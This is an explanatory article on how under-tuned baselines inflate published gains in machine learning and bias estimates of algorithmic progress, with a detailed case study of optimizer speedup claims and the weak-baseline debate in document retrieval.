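# How illusory gains affect estimates of algorithmic progress in machine learning

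## Algorithmic progress, baselines and illusory gains

In machine learning, algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It can come from better network designs, training procedures or settings. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) named it as one of three drivers of AI, along with data and the amount of computation, and the hardest of the three to quantify. Much of the evidence comes from papers in which researchers compare their own new method with someone else's older one. These comparisons are often unfair to the older method, and many of the published improvements shrink or vanish when someone repeats the comparisons with equal care on both sides. An estimate of algorithmic progress that relies on published improvements may therefore be too high. The size of any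 overestimate depends on how the estimate uses those improvements, and some estimates hardly use them.

### Measuring a gain in computation

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it does better on example data. The usual measure of the work involved is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total as

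$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 0.9 billion parameters and 18 billion tokens costs about 10^20 FLOP.

Researchers judge the result either by benchmarks, which are fixed tests with known answers, or by the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower loss is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula that ties loss to the size of the model and its data:

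$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, since text is never wholly predictable. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 between loss and computation for small transformers (the standard design for language models), which means that doubling the computation reduces the part of the loss above E by only about 6%. So a method that appears to lower the loss slightly can appear to need only half the FLOP.

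The compute-equivalent gain expresses any such difference as one number. If the old method reaches some performance with computation C, and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f, the gain is f. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the measure in order to compare techniques as unlike as prompting tricks and web browsing, and they calculate it from the other end. They take the scores of the old and the new version at the same computation C, estimate the computation C′ that the old version would need to match the new one's score, and divide C′ by C. In their illustration the old version needs five times as much, so the gain is 5. (The two routes agree only if the gain is the same at every scale, which is why Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function, f(C).)

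In this definition, Davidson and colleagues require the old version to be trained optimally, so that C is the least computation needed to reach its score. If the old method is badly tuned, the measured gain partly reflects the bad tuning. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training computation, because more training tends to help with everything, while a technique such as giving the model a calculator helps with arithmetic.

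Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older algorithm. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, which together imply a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes many of these estimates, prefers the term "software progress" for the broader quantity that also includes better training data.

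### Converting between rates

Some authors report the pace of progress as a halving time, the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half. Others give a yearly multiplier. For a halving time of h months the multiplier is

$$m = 2^{12/h},$$

so 8 months is 2.83x per year and 6 months is 4x. Economists' models tend to use the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of m. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, turns a halving time of 9 months into a rate of 0.92 per year.

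| Halving time | Yearly multiplier | Continuous rate per year | Total gain over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.68x | 0.52 | 8x |
| 12 months | 2x | 0.69 | 16x |
| 9 months | 2.52x | 0.92 | 40x |
| 8 months | 2.83x | 1.04 | 64x |
| 7.6 months | 3x | 1.10 | 81x |
| 6 months | 4x | 1.39 | 256x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 2.30 | 10,000x |

Small rounding differences in annual rates compound over several years. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about 8 months, or roughly 2.8x per year, which Epoch AI's own table lists as 3x. Over four years, this rounding raises the estimated gain from 64x to 81x.

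### How a baseline comes to be weak

A baseline is the existing method that a new one is compared against. It is weak if it would perform better with the tuning, data or training that the new method received. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a strong baseline is tuned with at least as much care and compute as the proposed method. An illusory gain is a reported improvement that disappears when the baseline gets equal treatment, though often only part of the improvement disappears.

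Unequal tuning is the most obvious cause of illusory gains. Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that someone must choose before training starts. A researcher who has worked on a new method for months has tried many values for it, but may well take the old method's values from an earlier paper. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe how Melis and colleagues retuned the LSTM, a design for text and other sequences that had hardly changed since 1997. It beat a series of supposedly better architectures, whose published improvements had come from tuning. Giving both methods identical settings doesn't solve this, because the best values differ from method to method. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retuned the standard optimizer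 (the rule that turns a model's errors into parameter changes) and concluded that many reported 2x speedups "simply reflect a weak baseline".

The baseline may also be out of date. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, cite Anthropic's release of Claude 3, which compared the model with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. More often, authors probably copy an old score. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked data, and found that 67.1% of the papers he analysed gave at least one method a score significantly worse than another paper had already recorded for it. This figure is high partly because one such score is enough to count a paper, even if it appears in a large table. The share of individual results that were outdated in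 this way was at most 29.6% on any dataset.

Different training data can produce a gain that has nothing to do with the method under test. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the older web datasets in one large comparison lie within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. That spread is small for datasets but larger than the gains from nearly all of the individual algorithmic changes they tested. A subtler error is to compare two methods partway through training. This can favor the wrong one, because training usually ends with a gradual lowering of the learning rate, and Wen and colleagues saw optimizers change rank during that phase.

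Luck can also produce illusory gains. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same method give slightly different scores. A team that reports the best of several runs for its own method and a single run for the old one will see a difference even if there is none. This inflates the new method's score rather than lowering the baseline's, but the effect on the comparison is the same. Leech and colleagues mention a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, from picking the best of 10,000 random starts. They list 44 questionable practices but make no claim about how common they are. They also mark under-tuning of baselines as plausibly accidental, and illusory gains don't require bad faith.

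Tuning only the new method can inflate its measured gain. In a hypothetical example, a team trains the old method with the learning rate from an earlier paper, and it reaches a loss of 3.00 after 10 × 10^19 FLOP. The team uses thirty trial runs to find a good learning rate for its own method, which then reaches 3.00 after 5 × 10^19 FLOP, and the team reports a 2x gain. A second team gives the old method thirty trial runs too and finds that it works better with a higher learning rate, reaching 3.00 after 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The new method's gain is therefore 5.5/5, or 1.1x, and the other factor of about 1.8 came from tuning the learning rate.

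The differences in loss are very small. With a loss floor of 1.9 and the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the old method trained with 5 × 10^19 FLOP would reach a loss of 3.07 before retuning and 3.01 after it, compared with 3.00 for the new method.

### Where a false gain enters an estimate

Suppose ten papers like this one each report a 2x gain when the true gain is 1.1x. Someone who estimates the field's progress by multiplying the published gains would get 1,024x, when the true product is about 2.6x, because multiplying the gains compounds the overstatement in each paper.

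Multiplying separate gains would overstate total progress even if each gain were measured accurately, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes one at a time and multiplied the results, they got a 21.7x gain over an LSTM. All the changes together gave 7.9x.

An end-to-end estimate instead compares finished models from different years by how much computation each one used and how well it performs, and attributes to algorithms whatever improvement the computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists infer technological progress from the growth that capital and labour leave unexplained. Ho and colleagues' estimate is of this type, and it does not use any paper's claimed speedup as an input. The optimizer from the invented example would add its real 1.1x gain to the estimate if developers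 adopted it and nothing if they didn't, regardless of the published claim. It is therefore a mistake to reduce an end-to-end rate by the share of published gains that turn out to be false.

Weak baselines can still distort end-to-end estimates of algorithmic progress, because the oldest finished model serves as the baseline for every later one. For example, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. But AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data, and after 62 it already had 99.6% of its final accuracy. If training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. A smoother learning-rate schedule for the later models also often raised their measured efficiency by 2 to 4x, with no meaningful change in final performance. Some of the study's other choices push the estimate down, because its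 copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original, and the later models had little tuning for AlexNet's modest accuracy. An end-to-end figure can therefore be biased in either direction, and finding out which requires examining the old models.

It is also unclear what should count as a bias, because better settings can be progress if nobody knew them before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that it gave too little to text. The correction required no new architecture, but Ho and colleagues calculate that it cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by 2 to 4x at the scale of the largest models of the time. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the original error to problems such as small test models and a badly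 set warm-up phase, or roughly, to weak experiments. The saving was real for anyone who had been following the old rule, but it is unclear how many developers had.

The same reasoning applies to the factor of 1.8 in the invented example. If practitioners already used the higher learning rate, the factor was never progress. If the second team discovered it, training did become 1.8 times more efficient, and the mistake was crediting the new optimizer. Hernandez and Brown seem to have had this difficulty in mind when they defined effective compute by imagining 2012 models with more computation, more parameters, more data and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". They did not specify how much tuning counts as "some". No one can prove that a baseline is optimally tuned, either, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that undiscovered "golden" settings for the older designs could shrink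 the gaps they report.

### Who relies on the rate

Regulators need to know the rate of algorithmic progress because several rules use training computation as a stand-in for capability. Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission must amend the thresholds when developments such as "algorithmic improvements" make that necessary. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a limit on training runs has to come down as efficiency rises, or developers will be able to train dangerous models without exceeding it. He cites estimates from 3x to 60x per year. The computation needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in a little over four years at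 3x, and in less than fourteen months at 60x. A regulator who plans for one of these rates and gets the other has a threshold that is either useless or catches many harmless models.

Policymakers generally see a narrower range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6x per year, based on a 2024 study, but even that range compounds to anywhere from 16x to about 1,300x over four years.

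Forecasters multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by the growth in hardware, on the reasoning in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that better algorithms have the same effect as more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the increase in training computation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at roughly 10,000x and multiplies it by 80x for four years of algorithmic progress at 3x per year, which gives about 800,000x in effective compute. At 2x per year the total would be 160,000x. Epoch AI points to two other disputes that depend on the same rate: how quickly a follower with less computation can catch up with a leading developer, and whether AI systems that do AI research would set off runaway improvement without new hardware.

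## Testing one claimed gain by retuning the baseline

For nearly a decade, most developers of language models have used the same optimizer, AdamW, which uses a model's errors to update its parameters. Researchers keep publishing replacements that they say reach the same loss with about half the training. These claims make a good test case because developers can usually swap in a new optimizer without changing anything else about the model, and because several groups have rerun the comparisons more carefully than in many of the original papers.

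Wen and colleagues list ten such claims: eight of a 2x speedup, one of 3x, and one of 1.4x, for an optimizer named SOAP. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took over 95% of the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so a real 2x speedup would cut a cost like that nearly in half. When they wrote, however, few developers had switched optimizers. The notable exception was the makers of Kimi K2, who used a variant of an optimizer named Muon.

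AdamW's update rule shows what there is to tune. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each step changes a parameter w by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right).$$

m is a running average of recent gradients, the slopes of the loss with respect to w, and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by the square root of v evens out the step sizes between parameters. The learning rate η scales the step, and the weight decay λ pulls w slightly toward zero each time.

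AdamW does this for every parameter separately. Muon and SOAP are matrix-based optimizers, which adjust a layer's whole table of weights together. Muon factors the table of averaged gradients as UΣVᵀ and uses only UVᵀ, which makes the step equally large along each of the table's main directions. Muon also has a learning rate and a weight decay, but the best values can differ greatly even between similar optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a simpler related optimizer.

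### Tuning eleven optimizers equally

Wen and colleagues released their benchmark in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026. They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters with AdamW and ten other optimizers. They used 1 to 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount of training text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter and was recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022.

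In the first of three tuning phases, the researchers listed possible values for every hyperparameter of every optimizer. AdamW has eight, including the learning rate, the weight decay, the batch size (how much text goes into each step) and the length of the warmup, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. They started near the values in the optimizer's own paper, tried every listed value of one hyperparameter at a time, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. They did this in six settings: the three smaller models at the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest at 2, 4 and 8 times that ratio.

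For AdamW on the 300-million-parameter model, doubling the warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it further to 3.263. Doubling the training text lowers AdamW's loss by about 0.10 at this size, so the two changes together helped about as much as training on roughly a quarter more text. This improvement is as large as many of the real gains between optimizers, even though the original settings were not bad.

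A full search is too expensive for larger models, so the second phase covered only the hyperparameters whose best values shift with scale. AdamW has four of these (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon has only the learning rate. They retuned these in six more settings. In the third phase they fitted a formula to the twelve best values of each such hyperparameter h,

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A}D^{-B} + \beta,$$

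and used it to choose settings for 1.2 billion parameters. As a check they ran the full search for AdamW at that size and the Chinchilla ratio. The formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve for each model size that gives AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens. The speedup is the number of tokens AdamW would need to match Muon's loss, according to the curve, divided by the number Muon used. Because both models are the same size, this ratio is also the compute-equivalent gain, except that it leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic. They cite earlier work that puts this overhead below 10% per step in a good implementation.

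### How much of the claims survived

The baseline was very weak. Many optimizer papers copied their AdamW settings from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a 100-million-parameter model, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing the learning rate alone. In their own search at 130 million parameters, they settled on 0.008, thirteen times as high, though other settings differed too. Five of the ten speedup papers used the GPT-3 recipe, and all five claimed a 2x speedup. An optimizer no better than AdamW could have shown a 2x gain against that baseline if its own learning rate was well tuned.

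One of the five papers, on an optimizer named Sophia, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW works best at a much lower learning rate when the text is poorly shuffled. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant lead over AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The SOAP paper was one of the few to tune its baseline separately, and its claimed gain of 1.4x was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

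Against the tuned AdamW, no optimizer gained more than 1.4x. Matrix-based optimizers gained about 1.3x on models up to 520 million parameters, and those that treat each parameter separately gained less than 1.2x on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, the gain from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1x, roughly the same as that from NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW based on an idea from 2016. Muon's gain did not improve benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on ten tests and the Muon model averaged 66.98.

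A gain of 1.1x is close to the limit of what this experiment could detect. On the fitted curve for AdamW, training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 10% more text lowers its loss by only 0.005 to 0.009, depending on the length of training. The extrapolated settings gave a loss 0.003 higher than the best ones, a difference the same size as the effect of 3 to 6% more text. The gain is therefore clearly below 2x, and probably below 1.4x, but it could easily be 1.05x or 1.15x.

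Wen and colleagues also extrapolate to 7 billion parameters, where their formulas predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW. The predicted difference in loss is about 0.002, which is smaller than the formulas' average error of 0.003 to 0.005, so this prediction deserves little weight.

Late in training, optimizers can change rank more than once as the learning rate falls and their loss curves cross. For example, a different weight decay can make the loss drop faster early on but then level off at a higher value.

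Researchers had known about most of these problems for years. Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the ranking of optimizers changes when every hyperparameter is tuned. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) retested the optimizers of their day in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, they found that the best optimizer depends on the task and that unequal tuning can account for most of a claimed speedup. The designers of AlgoPerf, a 2023 benchmark, responded to such findings by writing tuning budgets into its rules. In its later competition, matrix-based methods and the kind of momentum NAdamW uses still produced real gains over AdamW.

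### Running the test and paying for it

Someone who wants to check one claimed gain needs four things, which differ a lot in cost.

1. Both methods need the same tuning budget, over ranges wide enough that the best value does not sit at the edge. This is usually the largest expense. With eight hyperparameters and four alternatives for each, one round takes 32 training runs. A run at 130 million parameters and the Chinchilla ratio costs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and at 1.2 billion parameters it costs 85 times as much.

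2. The comparison has to cover several model sizes and several amounts of text. One run at 1.2 billion parameters and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio costs as much as 700 of the small runs, so hardly anyone can afford a full search there. The settings for the largest models have to come from a scaling rule, and the tester should check that rule for both methods.

3. Only finished runs count, each with its own complete fall in the learning rate. Results for 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio then take four separate runs with a total length of 15 units. Reading them all off one long run would take 8 units, so this step nearly doubles the bill.

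4. The final runs need repeating with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting parameters and the order of the data), preferably with the same seeds for both methods so that some of the luck cancels out. Four seeds make the final comparison four times as expensive but add nothing to the search.

Giving two optimizers the same tuning budget can still favor one of them, because some optimizers are harder to tune. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. When the researchers picked one candidate at random from a fixed pool of settings for each optimizer, Muon fell short of its best result by 13.66% on average and AdamW by 7.52%. A comparison with very few trials will therefore tend to favor AdamW, and one with many trials will favor Muon. It makes sense to use about as many trials as a developer would.

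The test can take little compute if the models are small. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, ran it on a variant of Muon in 81 training runs on a single modest GPU. The variant shrinks the weight decay coefficient along with the learning rate, while ordinary Muon keeps it constant. With one shared setting for both methods, the variant's loss was lower by 0.035 bits per byte (a form of the training loss), which corresponds to a 1.52x gain. After Xin tuned each method separately, the difference fell to 0.0026 bits per byte and the gain to 1.03x.

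Compared with the tuned values, the shared setting made the combined effect of learning rate and weight decay about five times too strong for ordinary Muon and about four times too strong for the variant. The bad setting hurt the variant less because the variant weakens its own decay as training goes on. Most of the 1.52x gain therefore came from how poorly the shared setting suited the baseline.

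Xin also shows when it is worth repeating runs with different seeds. Changing the seed moved the loss by about 0.001, which is small compared with a lead of 0.035 but large compared with one of 0.0026. After tuning, the variant still beat the baseline in all four pairs of seeds, so the remaining gain is probably real. However, the models are tiny, with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters (those the model uses on any one token). The share of the original lead that remained after tuning grew from about 10% at the smallest size to 21% at the largest, but the larger sizes had one seed each, and some of their best settings fell outside the range that Xin tried.

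A confidence interval around a claimed gain doesn't show whether the baseline was well tuned. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon needs 1.55x less computation than AdamW, with an interval from 1.49 to 1.63. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling the points on the loss curves and refitting, so it covers noise in the fit. If the AdamW runs had a poor learning rate, the whole interval would shift, and its width wouldn't reveal the problem.

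### Why two careful benchmarks disagree

Studies that tune all optimizers equally have not produced the same ranking. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models of 124 to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. At 720 million parameters, the clear leaders were AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a second, much slower running average of the gradients, and MARS, which reduces noise in the gradients. But in Wen and colleagues' results, matrix-based optimizers such as Muon beat MARS.

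Wen and colleagues suggest that most of the disagreement comes from batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS both average noise away, so they should do relatively well with small batches.

The explanation is plausible for AdEMAMix but fits MARS badly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, and that it did best at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues have a second explanation for the larger models, which seems stronger. Semenov and colleagues trained those models with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and did not retune for some optimizers. The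 searches by Wen and colleagues at 520 million parameters ended between 0.004 and 0.008. AdEMAMix was also not among the eleven optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, so their ceiling of 1.4x does not apply to it.

Semenov and colleagues also tried to reproduce SOAP's advantage over AdamW at 583 million parameters and found that three settings determined which optimizer won. SOAP won with the defaults of a popular codebase: a learning rate that falls only to 10% of its peak, a very small weight decay and an extra term in the loss. AdamW won when they let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the extra term. Even the most credible of the ten claims thus depends on settings that a reader might not think to check.

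*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of optimizers on models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and also found that their ranking changes with model size, text length and the kind of task. Any claim that one optimizer is best in general is probably false.

### Whether Muon's gain shrinks with size

For estimates of algorithmic progress, the trend matters more than the ranking. Frontier models have far more than 1.2 billion parameters, and a gain that falls from 1.4x to 1.1x as model size grows tenfold might be of no use to frontier developers.

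Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the trend. They thoroughly tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo on models with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they scaled the learning rate by a theoretical rule and made the weight decay per step inversely proportional to the network's width. With these rules, the three matrix-based optimizers kept a lead of about 1.4x over AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they gave Muon a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, its lead at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1x, close to the figure Wen and colleagues reported.

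So the gain may have shrunk partly because Muon was poorly tuned in the larger models. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's learning rate as the models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they ran a full search only for AdamW. But they ran full searches for Muon at up to 520 million parameters, and its gain was already smaller there than at 130 million. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, swept the settings of both optimizers broadly between 30 and 600 million parameters and also saw Muon's lead in loss narrow. Mis-scaled settings probably explain some of the decline, but it is unclear how much.

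Weight decay is the main suspected cause. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon, which has no weight decay on its matrices, gets worse relative to other optimizers as models grow, while a version with weight decay does well at every size they tried. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026), which shares some authors with the original benchmark, offers an explanation. Modern networks rescale the signals between layers, so multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant hardly changes what the network computes. The direction of the matrix matters much more than its size, and a step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. By keeping the matrices from growing, weight decay indirectly controls how fast they turn.

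Hyperball controls the turning speed directly. It fixes the length of each step, then scales each weight matrix back to its original overall size. The best learning rate then hardly changes with the size of the network, drifting by a factor of about 1.4 across the tests, compared with 2 to 4 under ordinary weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens as Muon with Hyperball to reach the same loss, and this speedup grew as training lengthened from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Ordinary Muon had a speedup of about 1.1x over AdamW in the same setup, so Hyperball itself contributes roughly 1.1x to 1.2x.

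Hyperball's inventors reported this gain for their own method, so it needs the same retesting as the others. It is more credible because several of them had just shown how weak baselines mislead, and because they measured it against an AdamW curve in the setup of their earlier benchmark. They also trained two 8-billion-parameter models, and the one trained with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower. However, they chose the settings of both runs by hand, so the result is encouraging but only weak evidence about the size of the gain.

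The estimates for Muon now look like this:

| Source | Model size | How AdamW got its settings | Speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2025), the original large-scale claim | 400 million to 1.5 billion | Shared with Muon | 2x |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 to 520 million | Separate search | About 1.3x, at most 1.4x |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Extrapolated, then checked | About 1.1x |
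| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Search at 190 million, then a scaling rule | About 1.4x |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | Setup of the earlier benchmark | 1.2x to 1.3x |

### Tokens, hours and later training

All these figures count tokens or the model's own arithmetic. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, points out that measuring progress per token, per step or per hour can give different results, because an update that achieves more per step may take longer to calculate. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. But AdamW did better on the language models for equal training time, because the standard Muon code spent over half of its training time on the optimizer's calculations.

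The problem persists in larger models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on image-generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its lead per step at every size and ended with a lower loss, but AdamW reached the intermediate losses in less time because each Muon step needs more computation and more communication between chips. An estimate of algorithmic progress in FLOP includes the extra computation but not the extra communication, although a developer who rents chips by the hour pays for both.

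A lower pretraining loss may also fail to produce a better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues pretrained models with each optimizer, then fine-tuned them on specific tasks and measured how much they learned and forgot. Muon's models did better after short pretraining and AdamW's after long pretraining, even though Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for a 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10, half the Chinchilla ratio, for a 600-million-parameter model. If this holds at larger sizes, some of Muon's measured gain would be useless to a developer who fine-tunes the model.

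The claims of 2x were therefore inflated, in some cases by a factor that could have been matched just by giving the baseline a better learning rate. Sophia's gain nearly disappeared at the sizes tested. But the matrix-based optimizers kept an advantage over a well-tuned AdamW in most of the equal-data comparisons, across groups with different code, data and tuning methods, and unequal tuning can't explain that. At around a billion parameters, Muon's real gain is probably between 1.1x and 1.4x, depending largely on how well its weight decay is scaled.

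## Judging whether a subfield's gains add up

The additivity test compares the sum of the improvements that papers claimed over some period with how much the best available system improved over the same period. It takes much less work than retuning baselines, which tests one claim at a time and which few people would do for every paper in a field.

Suppose paper i reports that its method raised a score from bᵢ to aᵢ. If every paper starts from the best result before it, each b equals the previous a, the terms in between cancel, and

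$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)=a_n-b_1.$$

The claims then add up exactly to the total improvement. When the sum is far larger, some papers must have started from something worse than the best known result. For example, if the best system scores 0.30 and ten papers in a row each raise a baseline from 0.25 to 0.28, they claim 0.30 in total while the best score hasn't moved. All ten measurements could be perfectly accurate. (Gains in computation multiply, so for them the test uses logarithms.)

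A gap between the two numbers can also have causes other than illusory gains. The ten optimizer claims multiply to about 1,075x, but a developer can normally use only one optimizer at a time, so the expected gain should be no more than the largest claim, 3x. Scores can hit a ceiling, and some papers aim to improve speed or understanding rather than the score. The test can therefore show that the sum of the claims is useless as an estimate, but it is less useful for identifying the reason.

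### Two decades of document retrieval

The best-known case of gains failing to add up comes from document retrieval, the research behind search engines. In the "ad-hoc" task, a system ranks a fixed collection of documents, often news articles, by relevance to a query. TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology since the early 1990s, supplies shared collections with human judgments of relevance. The usual score is average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top.

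In *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues reviewed eleven years of papers from one leading conference and five years from another. They found 108 that reported scores on these collections, 90 of them about improving document ranking. On the ad-hoc collections, the scores showed no upward trend. A paper's final score depended more on the baseline it started from than on the year it appeared. Only three papers contained ad-hoc results that beat the best automatic system from the original TREC evaluation. Terrier, a search system released in 2005 that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on one collection and beat all but four of the results published on that collection since Terrier's release.

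The best of many TREC entries is partly lucky, so it is a harsh standard. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the builders of those entries had worked without hindsight, and that a decade of "significant" gains should have overtaken them anyway. This reply is reasonable, but they also found that many results from 2008 were below the median entry of a decade earlier, which is more convincing because luck doesn't affect the median much.

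Scores kept rising on another task in the same survey, web topic distillation, in which systems look for the key pages on a broad topic. The same conferences published papers on both tasks, so lax reviewing can't fully explain the flat scores. Perhaps the web task was newer and had easy improvements left.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, 2016) think readers concluded too much from the survey. Its plots mix systems given only a short query with systems also given a longer description of what the searcher wanted, and the second kind usually had the best TREC scores. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew one of these plots for short queries only, some published results beat the best TREC score, and on two of the collections most did. So retrieval probably improved somewhat between 1998 and 2008, though by far less than the papers claimed.

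They also tested whether a technique that improves a weak system will improve a strong one. They applied nine variants of methods that make search results more diverse to 71 systems from TREC, then examined published data on another technique and 30 more systems. The techniques often improved weak systems but almost never improved strong ones, which they commonly made worse. Testing against many weak baselines gave little extra assurance. Even when a technique improved 75% to 100% of them, one could conclude only that it probably wouldn't harm a strong system. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that gains from older techniques, such as reducing words to their stems, added up on average but not in every combination. Gains may fail to add up because two techniques exploit the same signal, or because a new technique fixes errors that a strong system no longer makes.

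### Neural networks and the same baseline

By 2018 neural networks had become fashionable in retrieval, and the argument started again. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Lin compared the results of two recent neural papers, which he left unnamed, with a carefully tuned older method, BM25 combined with RM3. BM25, from the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. RM3, from 2004, takes words from the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. Lin tried every combination on a grid of settings, 27,500 of them for RM3 alone. The comparison used Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 usable queries.

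| | Best older baseline in the paper | Best neural model in the paper | Lin's tuned BM25 and RM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0.2865 | 0.2971 | 0.2973 |
| Second paper | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.2991 |

The first paper's gain disappeared on this measure, although its model stayed slightly ahead on another, the share of the top 20 documents that were relevant. The second paper's model was well below the old method, but that paper's main experiments used a different collection and included Robust04 mostly for context. Lin blames poorly tuned baselines more than anything else. Tuning a baseline carefully shrinks the gain a researcher can report, which makes their paper harder to publish.

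Lin admits that two chosen examples can't show how common the problem is. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up he co-wrote, measures this using 109 papers from 2005 to early 2019 with usable scores on Robust04. A third of them used a baseline below the median entry in the 2004 evaluation, and 23% reported a best result below that median. In 60%, the best result was below that of RM3 with its default settings, which require no tuning.

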